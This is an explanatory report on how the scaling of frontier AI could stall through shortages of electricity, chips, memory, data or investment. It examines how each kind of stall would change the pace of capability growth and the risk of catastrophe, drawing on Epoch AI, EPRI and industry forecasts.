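# How AI scaling could stall, and what each kind of stall would do to the risk

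## What scaling means and four ways it could stall

Scaling means making AI models more capable by putting more computation, and usually more data, into them. It has driven much of the field's progress since about 2010. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) has grown 4.4-fold a year since then. AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶, about a billion times as many.

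Growth at that pace needs ever more chips, electricity, text and money, and any of them could run short. A stall is a lasting fall in the growth of one of these inputs, or in how much a given amount of it improves AI. A stall would not necessarily reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI, though people who fear one, whether through engineered weapons or systems that escape human control, sometimes hope for a stall. Depending on what stalled, capability could grow more slowly, stop growing or be unaffected, and the danger could be just as large but come later or from different actors.

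### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its day. To build one, a developer needs chips to do arithmetic, data for the model to learn from, algorithms that turn the arithmetic and data into skill, and money. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into "H100-equivalents", named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on paper, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

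Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis prepared with more than 100 experts. Post-training then refines the model. The most important part of post-training for this report is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. On some tasks, an automatic verifier, such as a test suite for code, can score the attempts without a human. Pretraining used to take most of the compute. The later stages have begun to match and overtake it, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might go from human-level ability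 to superintelligence.

Developers also need compute for things other than training a finished model. Inference compute runs a trained model when people use it, including for long reasoning before it answers. Experimental compute is used for research runs that never become products. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final training runs of released models. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. A company that lost half its compute could therefore avoid halving its biggest training run by cutting experiments instead, but this would slow its research later.

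That research lets developers get more capability from each operation. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability; it doubles when the compute needed halves. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues assume that each year better hardware multiplies effective compute by 1.5, investment by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. Together these make 11.25, which they round down to ten. The algorithmic figure is the least certain of the three. They also cite an estimate of 6, which would double the result, and Bengio and colleagues give a range of 2 to 6.

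### Where the growth in compute comes from

Leaving algorithms aside, the growth of training compute splits into two factors:

**growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar**

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, compares real machines to estimate how fast computing speed and cost are growing. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The site that OpenAI's partners were building at Abilene, Texas, was to hold 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. That is about 160 times the computing speed in four years, or 3.55-fold growth a year. Compute per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year, so spending accounts for the remaining growth of roughly 2.5-fold a year (3.55 ÷ 1.4). Nesov's own estimate of the rise in cost, based on system prices, is slightly lower, at 2.35-fold a year.

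Suppose spending freezes, so each year's new system costs the same as the last. Compute still grows because chips get cheaper, but only 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 6.8 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 1.4), compared with 1.8 years at the old pace.

More recent measurements show faster growth. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, with two exceptions. The length of training runs comes from a separate Epoch AI study, and the world stock of chips comes from Epoch AI's data on chip production.

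| Quantity | Growth per year | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | not stated |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 2023 |
| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4× | 2020 |
| World stock of AI computing capacity | 3.3× | 2022 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 2024 |

The yearly growth factors for cost and performance per dollar multiply to 5.2, so the identity holds up well. With these numbers, if spending stopped growing, a tenfold increase in compute would take 5.8 years instead of 1.4.

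The growth figure here is 5-fold a year, higher than Nesov's 3.55, because Nesov compared only the speed of the machines, and developers have also been running them for longer. Training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year, and 3.55 times 1.4 is almost exactly 5. Runs can't keep getting longer, though. A developer who waits to start gets better chips and algorithms, so runs beyond about nine months stop making sense, and Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. In a 2025 conversation, Epoch researchers Sevilla and Edelman estimated that training compute would grow 2.5- to 3-fold a year without this lengthening. Some slowing is therefore likely even if nobody cuts a budget.

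A second reason to expect it is that a company's compute can outgrow the world's only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold that year. If the top two developers hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as world supply, whose growth is already slowing. The total computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect only a lull between chip generations.

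### The four stalls

A **compute wall** is a shortage of chips or of the electricity to run them. Buyers have the money but cannot turn it into computation, so compute per dollar stops improving or orders are delayed. A mild version of this occurred in 2026. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called chip production a binding constraint on the build-out, and Epoch AI noted in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* offered a version of the identity that suits this case, multiplying computing speed per unit of silicon by the amount of silicon produced and the share of it used in one training run. The commenter's growth rates for these factors over the next few years, 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5, multiply to about 3.3. The share's growth rate must eventually fall to 1, meaning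 no further growth, since no run can use more than all the chips there are.

An **investment collapse** would cut spending directly. With hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, yearly budgets would have to fall by more than 29% before they bought less computing power than the year before, and existing chips would keep working. Finances are stretched, and a June 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending at five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. But in August, after a case study of Anthropic, the same group judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

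In a **data wall**, developers run out of human-written text that a model has not already learned from. Both factors of the identity can keep growing, but a bigger training run on the same text improves the model less than it used to.

**Diminishing returns** are harder to identify because chips, data and money all keep growing, but each further multiple of compute brings a smaller gain. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute. Smaller gains are also a commercial problem. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute for a frontier training run costs about $500 million, and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If the gains stop earning that back, investors leave. Diminishing returns can therefore cause an investment collapse, as can a data wall.

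Bengio and colleagues, working with the OECD, set out four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They say a stall could come from diminishing returns from larger training runs and reasoning systems, limited access to compute or other critical inputs, a large drop in investment, or a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs. These causes closely match the four in this section, with data counted among the critical inputs.

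Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks. One is the data wall. Another, demand for money and natural resources that outgrows supply, covers both the compute wall and the investment collapse. Three more concern how much progress the inputs produce: current kinds of neural networks may be insufficient, research may get harder once the easy discoveries have been made, and models that learn from human concepts may fail to form new ones. The sixth is the difficulty of scoring work that is better than a human's, which would hinder reinforcement learning most. The last is a deliberate slowdown after an accident or a public backlash. It falls outside the four stalls because it is a political choice, and all the inputs would still be available.

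### Slowdown, plateau and ceiling

In a slowdown, capability still rises, but by less each year. On a plateau, it stops rising for some years, until the obstacle is overcome. A ceiling is a level that a method cannot pass, no matter how many resources go into it. A spending freeze alone causes a slowdown, as the arithmetic above shows.

Bengio and colleagues offer two historical comparisons. The discovery of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones. The speed of passenger aircraft climbed until about 1960 and then levelled off at 500 knots. The aircraft case was a plateau with commercial causes rather than a ceiling, since Concorde later carried passengers at twice the speed of sound. It is very hard to tell a plateau from a ceiling while progress is stalled. Genewein and colleagues leave open which of their bottlenecks would halt progress for years and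 which would only add friction. The closest to a true ceiling on their list is the inability to form new concepts, but they think that large groups of AI systems working together might get well past the human level even if each system is held back at that level.

### Where frontier AI stood in late 2026

AI capability showed no sign of a stall. The top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Genewein and colleagues cite a proof, constructed with AI, that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. Their other examples include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly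 a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. But in a November test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the two models that top the index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Spending had not stalled either. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. It is less certain that training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, because the leading companies publish little and Epoch AI has limited data on their models after early 2025. If that growth has slowed, capability still improved faster, so a slowdown in one input is poor evidence that progress is about to stop.

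### What decides the effect on risk

How long a stall lasts matters more than how sharp it is. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* argued that progress lags behind compute because developers take years to learn to use the compute they have already bought. If so, a sharp drop in compute growth by 2029 would not obviously slow progress until around 2031 or 2032. A shortage that ended within two years might be barely noticeable, but a long one could give safety researchers and governments extra time.

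Developers will also look for workarounds. If chips are scarce they can work on algorithms, and if text is scarce they can turn to reinforcement learning or to synthetic data, which is text that models write or rewrite. If a workaround succeeds, capability keeps growing, but the resulting systems may be of a different kind. Meanwhile, inputs that are not scarce can pile up, such as finished chips waiting for electricity. This stock of unused inputs, called an overhang, allows a sudden jump in capability when the stall ends, which could be too fast for safety testing to keep up.

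A stall could also change who can still train AI systems. Scarce chips favour companies that already own them or can outbid the rest, while a financial crash could make hardware cheap enough for many more groups. Followers may gain in either case, because most research compute goes on finding out what works, and a company that can learn this from the leader needs far less compute. Epoch AI found only mixed support for this idea in the three companies it studied. A stall at the top could then narrow the leader's margin and increase the number of developers with dangerous systems.

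A stall may also halt progress in some abilities but not others. Without new human text, a model could still improve at mathematics, programming or breaking into computers, where an automatic verifier can score each attempt, but improve little at work that only people can judge. Catastrophic risk depends on particular skills, so a stall that doesn't affect those skills could hold back most of AI's usefulness while doing little to reduce that risk.

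## Electricity as a limit on training compute

A data centre can run only as many chips as it can power, so a shortage of electricity limits training compute however much money a developer has. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI compared the possible constraints on scaling and expected power to become a limit before chip production did. In 2026, developers complained of shortages of both power and chips.

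### From the chip to the power station

An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. The rest of its server roughly doubles that, and cooling and other building loads add another 10 to 30%, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI. The total is about 1,700 watts per chip. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s, which at that rate needed 27 megawatts (MW). xAI's first cluster in Memphis had 100,000 H100s and a peak capacity of about 150 MW. At full size, the Abilene campus in Texas should draw 1,200 MW, as much as about 313,000 American homes at peak load.

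At this scale, the grid becomes the obstacle. A 10 GW campus would need more power than the largest American plant, the 6.8 GW Grand Coulee Dam, can produce. The country's biggest transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Before connecting a large site, grid engineers simulate how it would change the flow of electricity at peak demand. The utility then builds any substations and lines the simulation shows are needed. If the region also lacks spare generation, someone has to build power plants, which wait in their own queue.

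### Turning FLOP into gigawatts

The power that a training run needs follows from four numbers:

**power = training compute ÷ (length of run × utilisation × computation per watt)**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that the run achieves, typically 30 to 40%. Computation per watt has to include the power used by the whole site, including cooling. An example run, based on assumptions from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025), uses 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times as much as Grok 4's, and lasts 100 days at 30% utilisation on Nvidia's GB200 servers.

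1. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips must complete about 5.8 × 10²¹ operations a second.
2. At 30% utilisation, their rated speed must be 5.8 × 10²¹ ÷ 0.3, or about 1.9 × 10²² operations a second.
3. A site full of these servers performs about 2 × 10¹² operations a second for each watt it draws. Dividing gives roughly 10 GW, for some 3.7 million chips.

Doubling either the length of the run or the efficiency of the chips halves the power needed, and forecasts for 2030 depend heavily on both. On the assumptions above, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 40 GW, but Epoch AI's 2024 forecast was only 6 GW. Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 MW, and assumed that chips would be four times as efficient, that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes reduce the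 power needed by a factor of 24, so a run 5,000 times as large would need only about 200 times as much power, or a little under 6 GW.

### The forecasts, and how 2026 compares

Epoch AI (2024) estimated how much power a developer could obtain by 2030. Its estimate for a single site relied on contracts and reported plans, from Amazon's deal for 960 MW of nuclear power in Pennsylvania to a 5 GW campus for OpenAI and Microsoft. It concluded that a single site could probably get 1 to 5 GW, enough for a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

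For a run spread over several sites, "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" assumes that total American data centre capacity grows 15% a year, from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would use 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company held a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would have about 8 GW. Because the growth rates are uncertain, the paper gives a range of 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Its main conclusion, that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, is in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

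EPRI forecast demand instead. Its model divides the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute by the annual growth in run length (10 to 20%) and energy efficiency (33 to 52%). The power needed for the largest run then grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, from about 100 MW in early 2025 to between 1 and 2 GW by 2028 and between 4 and 16 GW by 2030. The model leaves out limits on supply, and Epoch AI warned in its own summary that the upper end might not be feasible. The model also assumes that developers will build bigger clusters to compensate when runs stop getting longer, but they might accept slower growth in compute.

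So far, the largest sites have grown roughly as EPRI predicted. The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That is 2.3-fold a year, near the bottom of EPRI's range. AI's total power capacity is well ahead of the forecast. EPRI put the world total at 10 GW for 2025 and expected more than 100 GW by 2030, but Epoch AI later estimated 30 GW for the end of 2025. If capacity grew from 30 GW at EPRI's rate of 60 to 70% a year, it would pass 100 GW in 2028. Some of the difference may be due to EPRI's starting figure being too low.

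Individual projects look worse. OpenAI plans for its Stargate programme to exceed 9 GW by 2029, but the programme had 0.3 GW running in April 2026. American developers had planned 12 GW of campuses for 2026, but only a third of that was under construction, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026).

### Too little generation, or too few connections?

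These delays could come from a shortage of power plants or of connections to them. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), an essay by Chris Gillett, argues that connections are the problem. Grid companies build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and much of the system sits idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. Yet the median wait to connect a new American power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

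Gillett blames the queue, because joining is nearly free and operators process requests in order of arrival. Developers file speculative requests, or several for the same project, and they have withdrawn 72% of all requests made since 2000. When a developer withdraws a request, engineers may have to redo the studies for those behind it. Data centres wait in a similar queue. By October 2025, those seeking a connection in Texas added up to 143.5 GW, far above the state's record total demand of 85.9 GW, and many will never be built. Gillett proposes auctioning places in a fast lane so that serious projects go first.

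*A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports a finding by the insurance broker Howden that power to data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000, while American grid capacity has grown 2%. These rates alone do not show a shortage of power itself, because data centres took only about 5% of capacity in 2025. Growth of 19% on that share uses up about 1% of the grid's capacity a year, half of what the grid adds. At constant rates, data centres would not absorb all of each year's new capacity until about 2030.

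But about half of the growth in demand comes from electric vehicles, heating and factories, according to Rob Gramlich, a grid consultant interviewed in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov 2026). On those numbers there is almost no slack even now, and AI's demand is growing much faster than 19%. Gillett's essay also reports that in 2025 PJM, the largest American grid, could not buy enough future generating capacity to cover its projected demand. The queue therefore better explains today's delays, and a shortage of generation at peak hours could follow before the end of the decade. Faster connections would help with both, since many projects in the queue are power plants.

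### Ways round the grid

Many developers now generate their own power. When xAI's Memphis site opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centres, 20 GW of it from the second quarter of 2026. All three work for SemiAnalysis, which sells such data to the industry. They estimate that a power plant for a gigawatt of computing costs about $5 billion and that the gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year, enough to cover the plant's cost in about 20 days.

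However, on-site plants are hard to finish. Holbrook and colleagues expect them to power only about 3 GW of American computing by the end of 2026, a small fraction of the orders. An air-pollution permit can take a year or more even in the fastest states. Pipelines run late, and skilled workers are scarce. Lenders want a signed customer before they pay for equipment, but customers want to see the equipment before they sign. Buyers commonly wait more than five years for a large gas turbine, so many have switched to smaller engines, and the number of manufacturers with large off-grid orders rose from 12 to 22 in a year. OpenAI's new 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, runs on more than 500 of these engines. Less than a year earlier, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI site with more than 1 GW of off-grid power.

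A cheaper option is to use the grid's idle capacity and cut consumption when demand peaks. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the American grid could take 76 GW of new data centres if they cut their consumption for 22 hours a year. Even if all 22 hours fell within a 100-day training run, the run would lose less than 1% of its time, and batteries could cover part of that. The obstacle is the rules of grid planning and electricity markets. Planners often assume that every site draws its full load at once, and *Power Access for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that markets can pay producers to cut output but have no comparable way to pay large customers to cut demand. Some utilities do offer interruptible connections. Horton thinks that private networks of solar panels and batteries could serve sites of about 100 MW. Larger sites also need high-voltage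 transformers, which have recently taken five years or more to arrive.

Developers can also split one run between sites, so that no single site has to supply all the power. Each site processes part of a batch of data and calculates how the model should change. The sites then combine their results, and every copy of the model gets the same update. Epoch AI modelled the 10 GW run above as split between 23 sites near American gas plants with spare capacity, connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Each batch takes about 4.8 seconds to process and 0.22 seconds to synchronise, which lengthens a 100-day run by five days at most. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

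Large companies already split training runs across sites. Google has trained Gemini models across several metropolitan areas, and Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes Microsoft, Google and others linking gigawatt-scale sites. But using more sites creates more points of failure and requires more permits, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can find them. Splitting a run doesn't increase the total electricity supply, so it helps far more when grid connections are scarce than when generation is.

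Building data centers abroad adds to the power available for training. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this lead fragile, since grid limits are tightening and political opposition is growing at home while Gulf states offer energy and capital. War is a risk in the Gulf. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the build-out but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment. China has much more room to grow. It connected 429 GW of new generation in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted in the Delaware Valley Journal. American export controls keep the best chips out of China, so its new generation mostly helps Chinese developers.

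The last way around a power limit is to use better chips, which do more computation with the same electricity. Energy efficiency has improved about 40% a year for leading AI chips and 26% for a wider set. If a developer's power supply stopped growing, replacing old chips with new ones would still raise its compute about 1.4-fold a year, the same pace as if its spending stopped growing.

### The case that power will not bind

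Epoch AI has become less worried about electricity since 2024. Its October 2025 study of multi-site training called securing power "a major challenge", but one unlikely to slow scaling much. A December 2025 newsletter, listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

The low cost of power relative to chips is a strong argument for this view. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI estimated that building and running a gas plant would add at most $6,000, or 20%, to the cost of an H100, which sold for about $30,000. The figure rises to about 40% by 2030, because the price of computation falls faster than its energy use. Even so, a company that can afford the chips can easily afford the power, even if it pays double for electricity or buys inefficient engines.

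Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, doubts that spending more would speed things up. Manufacturers build large transformers to order. They have reason to be wary of expanding, and may let orders accumulate rather than build new factories, because a fall in demand has hurt them before. American companies added more than 200 GW of power plants between 2000 and 2005, but new demand largely disappeared early in the decade. By 2005 the transformer maker ABB was closing facilities and cutting 10% of its transformer staff.

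The disagreement is over how quickly equipment makers respond to high prices. Engine makers have responded within a year, but transformer makers have been slower. So far the evidence supports Epoch AI's view, since total AI capacity has grown faster than forecast despite the late projects. Supplying enough power will get harder, though. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measures, each year's chips will need about 1.8 times as much new power as the previous year's, even after efficiency gains. At that rate, the new power needed each year would rise about tenfold in four years.

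### Local opposition and cancelled projects

Money is also of limited use in overcoming opposition from voters. Arshad reports that voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. In a survey that summer, 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area. New York State has imposed a moratorium, and two members of Congress have proposed a national one for sites above 20 MW.

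Electricity bills are a large part of the grievance. Researchers at Cornell University found that data centres on four American grids paid only 38% of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that the centres' growth caused in 2025. Some states now require developers to supply their own power, which protects other customers but adds more buyers to the crowded market for turbines and engines.

Opposition has moved and delayed projects more clearly than it has reduced total capacity. xAI put the power plant for its second Memphis data centre just across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let the turbines run for up to a year without an air permit. Some projects have failed, and their turbines are being sold second-hand. But Holbrook and colleagues reject the claim that half of the American capacity due in 2026 has been cancelled. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects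 50 to 60% of projects to miss the one- to two-year schedules their developers want. Developers could not avoid a national moratorium by moving to another state.

### How long a power limit would last

The length of a shortage depends on which part is missing.

| What is missing | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gas or solar plant, construction only | under 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | 5 years (median, 2025) | Osmonbekov |
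| Large gas turbine | more than 5 years | Horton |
| High-voltage transformer | 5 years or more | Horton |
| Electricity supply for a data centre in Northern Virginia | up to 7 years | CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* |
| Transmission line | about 10 years | Epoch AI |

A developer that finds itself short of power today could therefore wait five years or more for a full grid connection, or less if it can get engines or move to a better site. If the largest run were stuck at 2 GW for five years and run length stayed constant, better chips would raise its compute about 5-fold, compared with 1,300-fold at EPRI's rate of 4.2-fold a year. Capability would still rise, helped by algorithmic improvements, so the power shortage would slow progress rather than stop it.

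A longer slowdown is hard to avoid in the 2030s. EPRI expects American AI capacity to grow tenfold between 2025 and 2030, to about 50 GW. Horton points out that another tenfold rise by 2035 would require more electricity than all American customers now buy. During the gas boom of 2000 to 2010, the United States added an average of 25 GW of gas plants a year. If it matched that pace after 2030 and gave all the new power to AI, AI capacity would reach 175 GW in 2035, a rise of about 28% a year. With chips improving at 40% a year, the country's total AI compute could grow about 1.8-fold a year, so a tenfold increase would take four years.

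## Chips, memory and the time it takes to build

A developer with enough electricity still needs chips, and in 2026 developers could not buy as many as they wanted. A few companies make the parts of an AI chip, and a shortage of any one part delays the whole chip. New factories take years to build, so buyers can be unable to avoid a shortage even when they see it coming.

### From wafer to server

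An AI chip starts as a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory, or fab, prints many logic dies, the circuits that do the arithmetic. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced wafers, according to Epoch AI. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that supply the logic die with data fast enough to keep it running. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM.

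TSMC then joins the logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Its process, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections. Contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's Hon Hai build the finished chips into servers. TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. According to Epoch AI, installation took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Chips can therefore be running about half a year after they are ordered, if the factories have spare capacity.

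Packaging was the tightest step in late 2024 and early 2025, but capacity has grown quickly. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Tom's Hardware cites a projection of 120,000 to 130,000 by the end of 2026. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* reports that the gap between supply and demand should narrow from about 20% to 10% over the year.

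As packaging eased, memory became the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that four American designers, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025. Newer chips also need more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of a chip's components. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines that print the circuits.

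Wafer capacity grows most slowly. TSMC's rose only 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, and Epoch AI expected leading-edge capacity to grow 5 to 20% a year. But the four designers used only about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. The computing power of AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year. Faster chips account for a factor of about 1.44, so wafer use is growing roughly 1.7-fold a year. If that continues and total capacity grows 20% a year, AI's share will pass half in 2029 and reach the whole supply around 2031.

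### The shortage of 2026

The price of a standard 16-gigabit memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). This is ordinary memory rather than HBM, but the same three companies dominate both markets and have moved capacity to HBM. Much of the harm so far has fallen on other industries. The research firm IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall 16.7% this year. Team Group, a Taiwanese memory maker, can't get enough memory under its contracts and pays 30 to 50% extra on the open market.

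Buyers have already committed to much of the 2027 memory supply. Han (2026), in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*, wrote in August that manufacturers had finished most of their negotiations for 2027. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

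Most forecasts put the turning point in the memory shortage in 2028. Team Group's chief executive expects supply and demand to balance in the second half of that year at the earliest. *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle* (Masters, 2026), a Gartner analysis, forecasts that new capacity will not materially rebalance the market before 2028. *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27* (Hwang, 2026) also gives 2028, when a wave of new plants starts up. SK Hynix forecasts a shortage through 2030. That forecast deserves some suspicion, because a company selling long contracts benefits when buyers expect scarcity, but SK Hynix's own building schedule fits the later date. In August it broke ground on an HBM plant in Indiana that it expects to be a key American source by 2030, according to 东方财富网's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026).

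Leading-edge wafers are in short supply too. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large. He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC is adding capacity at record speed. 张, in *台积电法说会*, lists nearly 25 building projects and capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion this year. A second fab in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, ahead of schedule, and another in Tainan in the first half of 2028.

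### Why a glut could follow

Forecasts that supply will match demand in 2028 rely on new plants, but some people expect those plants to create a glut. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, whom Herbst cites, warns that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity.

The industry swings between shortage and glut because companies must order factories years before they know what demand will be. Suppose demand is growing 50% a year and a factory takes two and a half years to build. Companies that plan for that growth will expand to 2.8 times today's capacity. If demand grows only 20% a year instead, only 1.6 times today's capacity is needed, and the industry has about 75% more than it can use. The owners have already paid for the factories, so they keep them running even at low prices. Profits collapse,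 companies stop building, and there is too little capacity when demand next rises.

Manufacturers know this pattern, and their caution prolongs the shortage. IDC (2026) attributes part of the shortage to deliberate restraint by the big producers. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, less than half of its operating profit in the third quarter. In October, TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its investment budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Newer competitors may be less restrained. The investor site Webull reports that memory revenue at China's CXMT grew more than eightfold in a year.

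SK Hynix's chief executive argues that memory is no longer a simple commodity and that any downturn would be gradual (金融界, *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年*, 2026). Long-term contracts support his case because manufacturers can use them to decide how much to build, but they protect a manufacturer only while its customers can pay. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending. A glut caused by overbuilding would make scaling cheaper, while one caused by a collapse in spending would leave spare chips and fewer buyers.

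### Longer waits at larger scale

In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that these construction times would soon slow the growth of compute. It reasoned that investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because the returns are too uncertain. They will fund perhaps a tenfold increase and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next. But each successive increase requires things that take longer to build, so investors wait longer to see those earnings.

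| What a developer must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Get a fab significantly upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Get a new leading-edge fab built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

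From the top of the table to the bottom, investment rises 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by four to five years, or about a year for each tenfold increase. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, which Epoch AI assumed would grow 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times move the date to around 2035. The delay is five years, even though a trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases away, because the extra waits in Epoch AI's model accumulate as compute grows. Epoch AI acknowledged that lead times might lengthen only half as fast and that urgency can shorten them. For example, xAI built its first Memphis cluster in 122 days.

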